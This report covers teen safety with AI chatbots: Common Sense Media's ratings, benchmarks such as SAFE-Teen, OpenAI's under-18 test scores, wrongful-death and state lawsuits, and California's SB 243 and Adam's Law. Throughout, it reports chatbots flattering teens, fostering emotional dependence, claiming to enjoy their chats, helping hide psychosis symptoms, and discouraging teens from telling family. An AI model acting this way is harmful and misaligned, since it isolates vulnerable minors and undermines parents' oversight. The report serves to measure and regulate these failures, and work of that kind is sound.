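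In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI would support a California ballot measure on children's AI safety that Common Sense Media had written.

Any influence from OpenAI's funding should have favored ChatGPT, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst possible rating. Funding from Anthropic raises a different concern because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense Media rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk", better than ChatGPT, Grok or Google's Gemini for schools. There is no evidence that funding affected any of these ratings, but it is still relevant to anyone using them to choose between chatbots.

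According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, strengths can't offset failures on severe harms, and even an infrequent severe harm is enough for an "unacceptable" rating. The institute also requires a chatbot to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. These are reasonable standards for a product that millions of teens use. But a chatbot could improve a great deal and keep the same rating, so the individual results are more useful than the rating to a parent who wants to know whether ChatGPT has got better.

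### Earlier tests of other chatbots

Common Sense Media tested the teen version of Gemini in September 2025, before Google published its persona protections. Gemini did well on personality limits. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* reports that it clearly told teens it was a computer and not a friend, and that it consistently refused to act as a companion or engage in any role-play. A year later, ChatGPT was still telling teens that it liked chatting with them. The Gemini results show that a company can build a general-purpose chatbot that turns down the role of friend, but they don't support a proper ranking of the two chatbots because the testers used different prompts on each.

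Gemini did much worse on secrets. When a tester described experiences that could be early signs of psychosis, it supported keeping them private and suggested ways to do so. In another conversation, it raised the possibility of a delusion but backed down when the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. Gemini refused to be a companion, but personality limits like that don't prevent these responses, because it could still agree with a teen without claiming to be a friend.

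In November 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI covering 13 mental-health conditions. The testers used teen accounts for all but Claude, which doesn't allow minors. The chatbots mostly handled short exchanges well when the tester stated the problem plainly. In longer conversations, where symptoms came out gradually, they missed warning signs and their safeguards weakened. Common Sense Media rated all four unsafe for mental-health support.

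Those results are for models from late 2025, such as ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and don't show how current models behave. The difference between short and long conversations is more likely to have lasted, because short, explicit prompts are easy for testers to write and score and for companies to train against. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes two other studies that simulated conversations with distressed users and also found serious problems.

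Testers have published less evidence from teen accounts on Grok and Meta AI. Common Sense Media has rated both Grok and ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk", but a single severe failure can produce that rating, so the shared rating doesn't show whether the two chatbots fail in similar ways. The 2025 comparison covered Meta AI's handling of mental health and didn't test whether the assistant would call itself a teen's friend. The Wall Street Journal's earlier tests covered relationships, but Meta has since changed its rules and closed its AI characters to teens.

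## What benchmarks and companies' own tests measure

Testers who use a teen account see the replies a teen would get, but they can send only a few thousand prompts and rarely send the same ones to every chatbot. A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers can run on many models, which makes comparison easier. But it usually bypasses the app and sends prompts straight to the model through the interface that software developers use. A benchmark score is therefore evidence about the model, which is only one part of the system that answers a teen.

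### How a benchmark for minors is built

Researchers start by writing or collecting prompts. They decide whether to state the user's age in the model's instructions or only hint at it in the wording of the prompts. They also write a scoring guide that defines a good reply. A person can use the guide to grade the replies, but when there are thousands, another language model usually does it.

A test result can depend as much on the scoring guide as on the chatbot. Suppose the 14-year-old writes that the chatbot is her only friend, and it replies, "I'll always be here for you." That reply would pass under a guide that covers only forbidden content, but fail under one that covers encouragement of dependence. A third guide might also require the chatbot to point her towards another person, in which case a kind, harmless reply would fail if it didn't do so.

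Scores also depend on what the model can tell about the user's age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested this with questions typical of children aged 7 to 11. Hints that a child was writing raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. A benchmark that always states the age therefore measures something close to the best case, whereas a teen whom age prediction hasn't yet identified gives the model only hints.

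### From forbidden questions to whole conversations

The early benchmarks mostly tested refusals. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) first examined how pupils used and misused a chatbot in a middle school, then tested whether six models would refuse unsafe questions from children. The results varied substantially. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) reported "critical safety deficiencies" in models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Both sets of scores are now out of date because they describe models from early 2025 or before.

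Refusal tests would miss a chatbot that acts as a girl's best friend, but later benchmarks measure more than refusals. *SproutBench* (2025) sorts its prompts into 20 types of child-safety problem and checks whether replies are psychologically safe and socially constructive. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, replaced fixed prompts with simulated children who hold whole conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) combines single prompts with longer exchanges. In its tests, even the leading models gave some replies that received negative scores.

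| Benchmark | Ages | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues, March 2025 | Children | 299 prompts |
| Jiao and colleagues, June 2025 | 7 to 12 and 13 to 17 | Child and teen scenarios |
| *SproutBench*, August 2025 | 0 to 18 | 1,283 prompts |
| Murali and colleagues, October 2025 | Four developmental stages | 1,200 simulated conversations |
| Arif and colleagues, May 2026 | 7 to 11 | Prompts and simulated conversations in ten categories |
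| *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, September 2026 | Adolescents | Prompts and longer exchanges, 13 models |

### Eighteen chatbots and a simulated teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the benchmark most directly relevant to personality limits. It reports on 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 scenarios involving teens aged 13 to 17. One language model played the teen for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot on 22 criteria as pass, partial or fail.

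The method's best feature is that it branches conversations. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it twice, once with the teen agreeing and once with the teen declining. The two versions were identical up to that point, so the teen's answer probably explains any consistent difference afterwards.

The researchers also ran everything twice, once with no added instructions and once with a system prompt based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and included instructions to avoid romance and emotional dependence.

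The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. But when a teen only hinted at suicide, chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time with or without the prompt. Written instructions seem to work well against behaviour they explicitly mention, but much less well when the model has to detect a risk from indirect signs.

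The fall in failures to 15% makes the chatbots look better than they are. Partial passes on emotional dependence rose from 42% to 67%, and only about 18% of replies fully met the criterion, up from 4%. Counting partial passes as successes would raise the success rate for the same replies from 18% to 85%.

The overall failure rates also reflect a strict scoring rule. Mock and colleagues count a criterion as failed if the chatbot fails it in any branch of a scenario, so a chatbot that handles eight branches well and one badly still fails the criterion.

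Chatbots failed more often on emotional dependence when the teen declined outside help. Without the added prompt, the failure rate rose by 17.6 percentage points, and the pattern held for 17 of the 18 chatbots. With the prompt, it rose by only 1.6 points. The text that some models write before answering suggests a reason. In a minority of cases, this text identified a risk, but the model still skipped or postponed a step the criterion required, almost always because the teen had already refused. Accepting a refusal sometimes respects the teen's wishes, but the teens who most need help from another person may also be the ones who keep refusing it.

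The grading is also uncertain. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the items they checked, but most of those items only concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 items about the quality of the reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is high enough to trust a fall from 54% to 15%, but not to rank two chatbots a few points apart. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measures how well language models acting as judges detect unsafe exchanges with companion chatbots, though it isn't specific to minors.

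Mock and colleagues cover secrecy only indirectly. In one published example, a chatbot supports a teen's wish to keep self-harm secret, but they use it to illustrate emotional dependence and give no separate rate for secrecy. The three risk areas are acute harm, medical boundaries and the chatbot's relationship with the teen, and none of them addresses a teen who wants to bully a classmate.

### OpenAI's scores for users under 18

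OpenAI first published separate test results for minors on 6 August 2026, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two models it introduced in ChatGPT that day. The table shows the scores, converted to percentages, alongside those of the model that ChatGPT had used since June.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
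| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

A score is the share of replies that OpenAI's policies for minors don't forbid. Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders, so roughly 19 replies in 100 broke those policies. OpenAI built the tests from some of its most challenging real cases and warns against reading the scores as rates in normal use.

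Sol's score for emotional reliance, the category closest to personality limits, fell by 1.6 points, which may well be noise, while scores for eating disorders and age-restricted goods rose sharply. This fits the live testers' finding that summer that ChatGPT's friendly manner hardly changed. The six categories don't include bullying or keeping secrets from parents.

In the card, OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, which is hard to reconcile with the 17-point rise in the eating-disorder score in the table. A rise that large would just reach significance with 50 independent replies per model. The test probably had many more, since two versions of GPT-5.5 scored 63.5% and 63.7%, and a gap that small requires hundreds of replies if both models answered the same number. OpenAI may have used a few prompts many times each, which would make the replies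 less informative than their number suggests. It could resolve the question by publishing the number of prompts and replies.

OpenAI reports that later models did better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains again on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI had moved more of its teen safety work into the later stages of Astra's training. GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, also beat its predecessor in all six categories. GPT-6 Luna beat its predecessor in five and scored lower on self-harm, though the drop was not significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, also have sections on minors.

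Google, Meta and Microsoft don't appear to publish an equivalent table for their chatbots. Anthropic has less reason to, since it bars minors from Claude. For Gemini, SAFE-Teen offers a partial substitute. Of the 18 chatbots tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate without the teen prompt (62.4%), and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest with it (43.6%). But Mock and colleagues tested the models through the developer API, without the protections Google adds for signed-in teens, so these figures may overstate how often the Gemini app fails. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a score of 63.5%, which its critics can use against it.

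### Turning a rule into a label

Every score of this kind depends on someone deciding which replies break a rule. OpenAI keeps some of its policies private, but it has released a tool that shows how this step works. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that anyone can download and use with their own written policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that developers can change a rule without retraining the model, because it reads the policy each time it classifies a text. Conventional classifiers instead learn their categories from large sets of labelled examples.

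In March 2026, OpenAI added the six teen policies for outside developers. According to the *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a developer picks the policy that fits the risk and passes it to the classifier along with the text to be judged. OpenAI released the policies because even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much.

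One of the six covers romantic or violent role-play, and the wording of the rule matters. To take an invented example, "Flag inappropriate romantic role-play" is vague. A precise version would be "Flag any reply in which the chatbot speaks as the user's romantic partner. Do not flag stories about other people or lines from a published play."

| Reply to a teen | Vague rule, strict reader | Vague rule, lenient reader | Precise rule |
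|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a jealous question as the user's boyfriend | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Reads Romeo's lines for an audition | Flag | Allow | Allow |
| Writes a short story about a school romance | Flag | Allow | Allow |
| Tells the user, outside any role-play, that they are special to it | Flag | Allow | Allow |

Suppose a test set contains ten replies of each kind and 60 harmless ones. Under the vague rule, the strict reader flags 40 replies and the chatbot scores 60%. The lenient reader flags ten, and the same chatbot scores 90%. A language model acting as judge can switch between the two readings from one reply to the next, producing an arbitrary score between the two.

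The precise rule fixes the disagreement, but it also allows the last reply in the table, arguably the worst of the three it lets through. Telling a lonely teen that she is special isn't role-play, so it needs a separate rule on emotional dependence. OpenAI's pack has no such policy, but everyone.AI, which advised on the pack, wrote its own to cover exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI reasonably calls its policies a starting point and not a guarantee of teen safety, but developers who install all six could easily believe they have covered companionship.

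### Why a chatbot can score well and still fail

Some failures take time to develop. Arif and colleagues found that quality dropped by up to 0.959 points on a five-point scale during simulated conversations with children. OpenAI also simulates conversations, though not specifically with teens, and measures the share of individual replies that comply with its policies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% on emotional reliance. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the rules, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation (1 − 0.961²⁰). Real failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true share is probably lower, but the compliance rate per reply will nearly always be higher than the rate per conversation. Both these simulated conversations and SAFE-Teen's are much shorter than a month of nightly chats.

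On the same test, the self-harm score fell significantly, from 96.7% for the June model to 90.1% for Sol. OpenAI released Sol anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. That could be right, since the test's simulated users are deliberately adversarial and most people aren't. But outsiders can see only the test results, not OpenAI's data from real users.

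Testing a chatbot on hard cases chosen by the company makes it look worse than it is in daily use, but can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with no failures in common. On a test built only from the first model's failures, that model would score 0% and the second 100%. OpenAI built its general safety tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so a newer model starts with an advantage. The effect on the under-18 scores is unknown, because OpenAI has described the under-18 test cases only as challenging examples drawn from real use.

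A reply can also break a company's promise while complying with the policy used to score it. It is unclear whether OpenAI's graders would mark ChatGPT down for telling a tester that it liked their chats. If they wouldn't, a score of 92% on emotional reliance and the Youth AI Safety Institute's findings on friend-like behaviour could both be accurate.

The largest gap is between the model tested and the product people use. To check the model's underlying behaviour, OpenAI ran its August tests without what it calls system-level safeguards. This is sensible, because a filter can hide the fact that a model has got worse. But the product may do better than the score, since a filter could catch some of the bad replies.

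It may also do worse. The under-18 scores don't apply to a teen the system treats as an adult, and Common Sense Media noted on launch day that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the system detects teens who are logged out or gave a false age. The scores also don't cover parental alerts and break reminders, which are part of the software around the model. Those features failed in the live tests while the model's scores were going up.

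### What an outsider would need

A parent can't check any of these figures, and at present a researcher can't either. To do so, they would need at least the following for each published score:

- the number of prompts and replies in each category, with a margin of error
- the exact policy that the judge applied, and how often the judge agreed with human experts
- a sample of the prompts, and an account of how the company selected them
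- the model version, the date, and the protections that were switched on

Uncertainty about the last item has already made some results hard to interpret. OpenAI tested without system-level safeguards in August and "with U18 protections in place" in September, but that phrase could mean the teen instructions alone or the filters as well. The institute's "before" results are similarly unclear because OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, in the middle of the first round.

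There are good reasons not to publish every test prompt. A company could train its next model on public prompts and get an excellent score without making the model safer. Some prompts are also dangerous in themselves. Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios partly because some involve requests for suicide methods.

Confidential access would avoid both problems, and OpenAI already gives it to some outsiders. Before releasing Astra, the company let four private organisations look for ways around the model's safeguards, and it reports that they could see which stage of the system had blocked a request. Child-safety researchers with the same access could run the same conversations on the bare model, on the model with its teen instructions and on the finished product. They would then know which layer had failed, something neither a benchmark nor a tester with a teen account can reliably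 establish.

Even that wouldn't show how often real teens receive bad replies. To measure that, a company would have to sample conversations from teen accounts, remove identifying details and let someone independent grade them. This raises a privacy concern, since these are often the conversations a teen would least like a stranger to read. But OpenAI already uses real conversations to build its tests, so the main question left is who else may check the grading. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, which tests models on invented scenarios, states that its scores "do not establish suitability for unsupervised use by adolescents".

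## What courts, regulators and laws have required

Nobody can test every conversation, so parents also depend on companies facing consequences when their chatbots break promises. A family can sue over harm to a child but has to prove the injury, and a state can seek penalties for misleading the public about safety if it proves the claim was misleading. A legislature can also turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Such duties are the best fit for a chatbot that acts too much like a friend, because a prosecutor may be able to enforce them without proving injury or a misleading claim.

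### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill that lawmakers later named after him. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT, which had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

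Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and, in the same months, encourage a boy not to involve his family. The number of referrals is therefore weak evidence of whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

His parents still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct contributed to his death, which is difficult because a suicide rarely has a single cause. But a lawsuit lets them demand the full chat logs and internal records, which no outside tester can obtain.

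*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, helped file four complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after bringing a dozen earlier ones with other lawyers. California's courts have combined many of the earlier cases in one coordinated proceeding, and the group expects the new cases to join it. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

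In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The company later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether its safeguards were adequate. Character.AI is a companion app, but the judge's reasoning about design could also apply to general-purpose chatbots. Other courts don't have to follow it.

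Other families accused Character.AI of the kind of conduct that the published rules on secrecy and dependence are meant to prevent. The parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta allege that its chatbots encouraged her isolation, and a Texas family alleges that the chatbots turned an autistic teenager against his parents. The settlements did not establish whether such allegations are true.

The lawsuits seem to have changed products even without a verdict. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after several suits, and OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. But this pressure comes only after a grave injury. A girl who gradually stops seeing her friends because she prefers ChatGPT would struggle to win damages, even if ChatGPT repeatedly broke OpenAI's rules.

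### Lawsuits over the promise itself

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

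All nine suits concern OpenAI's own products, so they directly involve general-purpose chatbots. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight October complaints emphasise, to varying degrees, what OpenAI told parents. The complaints cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, which OpenAI chose, and its easily bypassed guardrails. The states also argue that flattery and imitated emotion in some models show that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. But most of their examples of harm involve violence, suicide or dangerous medical advice, so the courts could decide these cases without ruling on whether ChatGPT acts like a friend.

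In a case like this, a state generally has to show that the company's public claims were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Specific claims, such as a promise that ChatGPT won't imply it has feelings, are easier to disprove than vague ones like "built with safety in mind" because they can be compared with ChatGPT's replies. This gives a company worried about such lawsuits an incentive to publish vaguer rules.

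The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can also act against deceptive claims. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, including how they enforce their own rules. The inquiry covers general-purpose chatbots. The FTC issued the orders under its power to gather information for a study. It did not accuse any of the seven companies of breaking the law or order them to change their chatbots.

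In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also sent a warning letter to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The letter included parents' reports of chatbots that told children they had no friends, claimed to feel abandoned, or instructed children to hide a relationship from their parents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't say which product each report involved, so it's unclear how many involved general-purpose chatbots. The letter imposes no penalty, but a company that received it can't easily argue later that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

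### What New Mexico won from Meta

In New Mexico's case against Meta over misleading safety claims, a jury found in March 2026 that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. It had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who would not have used Meta's platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks.

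The same method could produce a large penalty for a chatbot that many teens use. But this part of the trial focused on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's statements about them, so the $375 million is not mainly a penalty for misleading parents about AI. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court based its later finding about chatbots on testimony from the second part.

In the second part, a judge decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning harm to the whole community. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the money is for five years of mental-health screening, treatment and education, and is meant to repair harm rather than punish Meta.

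This order applies to chatbots, but its clause on romantic or sexualised interactions with children, quoted by KSL NewsRadio, is narrow. The clause would cover a chatbot that declares its love, but not one that calls itself a teen's only friend or helps with an insult.

Teens may not notice any difference for a long time. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and said it would appeal. Attorney General Torrez expects the appeal to take "months, if not years" (KANW, 2026). If the order survives, the court will supervise how Meta carries it out, which is an advantage over a voluntary promise.

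The judge did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, partly because Meta's competitors use them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. A strict order about one company's chatbot would create the same problem, since a teen could switch to another company's, and only a law can bind all the companies at once.

The judge also found that the regular reports Meta cited in its defense, which show how much content breaks its rules, were not enough to correct its misleading statements. An expert had testified that the reports measure Meta's performance against its own ability to detect problems, which can differ greatly from what teens experience. The reports were also hard to find on Meta's website and in its app. OpenAI's safety scores for users under 18 have similar weaknesses, because OpenAI writes the policies behind the scores and publishes the results in technical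 documents that few parents read. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow this judge, but his reasoning suggests that publishing a score wouldn't excuse a misleading promise.

### California's first chatbot law

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by what they can do, regardless of how a company advertises them. A chatbot qualifies if it gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law's exclusions include customer-service chatbots and video game characters.

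The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots under this definition because they recall earlier chats and use emotional language. This conclusion is not a court ruling. A company would have a weak argument that its homework assistant exists for productivity if the product also retains what a girl wrote about her friends last week.

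When a company knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to tell the user that they are talking to AI and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law also requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It has no rule on friendship, secrecy or bullying. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

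### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine and goes much further. The full text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the earlier definition of a companion chatbot, so it should reach general-purpose chatbots too. From 1 July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a minor:

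- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising the child excessively, discouraging breaks or suggesting a need to return often
- discouraging the child from telling a professional or an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern
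- encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide chatbot use
- encouraging the child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others

The first five items turn much of Google's and OpenAI's personality limits into law. They also cover replies that OpenAI's wording about *initiating* closeness may permit, because the law applies regardless of who brought up the relationship. If ChatGPT tells a 14-year-old in California in August 2027 that it likes their chats, a prosecutor could argue that the chatbot claimed to be capable of emotion.

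One such reply wouldn't prove a violation, though. The law requires only reasonable measures, and OpenAI could cite its training and test results. The case would be stronger if testers got the same reply hundreds of times and OpenAI had known about it for months.

The secrecy rules cover a chatbot that discourages a teen from telling anyone about an eating disorder, but they don't clearly cover one that suggests ways to hide it when asked, because "conceal usage" seems to refer only to use of the chatbot. The phrase "appropriate adult" is better chosen, since it lets the chatbot direct a gay teen with a violent father to a teacher instead of the father.

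The law covers encouraging bullying if the likely harm is severe. It could apply to a chatbot that urges a boy to humiliate a classmate, but probably not to one that writes a mildly cruel nickname on request. The law doesn't list belittling the teen who is using the chatbot, although companies must assess the risk of severe psychological harm to minors in general.

### Time limits, alerts and penalties

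Adam's Law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications and limit a minor to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Unlike ChatGPT's break reminders, the daily limit would still apply to a teen who kept opening new chats.

In California, a chatbot must not use memory to carry personal details between conversations for users under 16 unless a parent allows it. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it may do so by default if the company has effective controls, for example to stop memory from reinforcing conversations on risky topics. OpenAI has memory on by default for most teens, so it will have to change this for users under 16 in the state.

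Under the final text of California's chatbot law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent *or* give the teen a direct connection to a crisis line. It should not choose the alert if that would risk serious harm to the child, an exception that protects teens with dangerous parents. Parents therefore can't assume that the law guarantees an alert, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

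The state's attorney general and certain other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child actually harmed by a breach of the main safety duties can also sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The right to sue belongs to "a child", not only to a child who uses the chatbot, so a bullied classmate could arguably sue as well.

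Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, but most of its own duties don't start until July 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the state will apparently have no legal requirement for break reminders in the first half of 2027. The older rule that every companion chatbot needs a protocol on suicide and self-harm remains in force.

### Why OpenAI supported it

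OpenAI's position on California's rules has changed. In 2025 its lobbyists opposed a similar bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI then prepared its own ballot measure, which largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's competing measure would have added new bans. The two organizations merged their proposals in January 2026 but dropped the effort after child-safety and civil-society groups argued that the legislature should handle the matter.

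In August, O'Leary (2026) endorsed SB 1119 in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* and listed the requirements OpenAI strongly supports, including age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental tools and crisis support. The list omits the two-hour limit and the bans on flattery and claims of emotion, though O'Leary points to related limits in OpenAI's Under-18 Principles.

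In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) called memory integral to a safe experience, saying it helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. That is plausible, since a chatbot with no record of a user's earlier crisis can't take it into account. But memory makes a chatbot a better confidant too, so OpenAI also has a commercial reason to defend it.

OpenAI's support for the law carries some weight because the law exposes the company to lawsuits and limits how long teens can use ChatGPT. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to support it. The law binds its competitors too, and OpenAI has less left to build because it already has a teen mode, but these motives don't make the law worse. Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI, also welcomed the law as a "serious and much needed step forward", according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

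### Federal proposals and other countries

The GUARD Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also require chatbots in general, including ChatGPT, to verify users' ages and regularly tell them they are talking to an AI. The ban applies to chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction, so courts would have to decide when a homework helper with a warm personality counts as a companion.

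The CHATBOT Act, which senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, relies on parents instead. It would let them set time limits, adjust privacy settings and disable rewards and push notifications, according to Ambrose.

Most of the main laws outside the United States were not written to address a chatbot's personality. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose chatbots and forbids AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that used guilt to keep a lonely child talking might break this rule, but a regulator would have to show the harm. Britain's Online Safety Act requires covered services to protect children from bullying content, but it was written for search engines and services where users share content, so it may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. In Australia, industry codes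 that took effect in March 2026 restrict minors' access to sexual and self-harm content from chatbots and other services.

| Law or bill | General-purpose chatbots | Personality | Secrecy | Harassment | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Probably covered | AI notices only | No | No | Injured users |
| Adam's Law (California) | Probably covered | Yes, in detail | Partly | Encouraging severe harm | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
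| GUARD Act (US bill, as introduced) | Age checks and notices | Bans companions for minors | No | Encouraging violence | Federal and state attorneys general |
| AI Act (EU) | Covered | AI notices; no harmful exploitation of age | No specific rule | No specific rule | National and EU authorities |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Depends on features | No | No | Bullying content on covered services | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
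| Industry codes (Australia) | Depends on the content a chatbot can produce | No | No | No specific rule | eSafety |

### Bans, testing or parental controls

California's AB 1064, the strictest proposal to reach a governor's desk, would have prohibited offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because, according to his veto message, it could amount to a ban on minors using the technology at all (California Legislature, *AB 1064*).

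His concern was reasonable, because a language model always has some chance of writing a bad reply. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one reply out of ten million, and a million teens each received ten replies a day, about one teen a day would get such a reply. A company that knew this could hardly claim that its chatbot was incapable of encouraging self-harm. Under Adam's Law, the company could keep serving teens if it had taken reasonable measures.

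Supporters of the stricter approach can answer that no one accepts a toy that injures one child a day, and that companies will build better safeguards only if they would otherwise lose their young users. This argument is strong for products designed mainly to simulate romance or friendship, but weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because teens would lose many other uses. O'Leary says that nearly nine in ten teens who use ChatGPT in a given week use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. That is OpenAI's own figure, but it is consistent with surveys of young people.

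Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes bans, age checks for all users and legal time limits. Ambrose argues that lawmakers are copying failed social media rules, and that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork that is costly to follow and protects few children. ITIF prefers transparency, safeguards aimed at documented harms, and parental controls that each family can adjust. It also warns against scapegoating sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users.

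Parental controls suit families better than one rule for everyone, since a 17-year-old revising for exams may need more than two hours with a chatbot. But the controls help only if a parent sets them up and they work. In testing, ChatGPT's parental alerts often failed. Lonely teens with inattentive parents are also the least likely to have a linked account.

Adam's Law offers a sensible compromise because its limits apply to every minor, but a parent can relax them. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in July as too prescriptive, while some child-advocacy groups wanted it stronger.

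The law also requires a company to assess the risks to children itself before it offers a new or substantially modified chatbot, explain its methods and reduce the risks it finds. No regulator has to approve the result, so companies can release improvements quickly, including safety improvements, but a careless company can also judge its own work.

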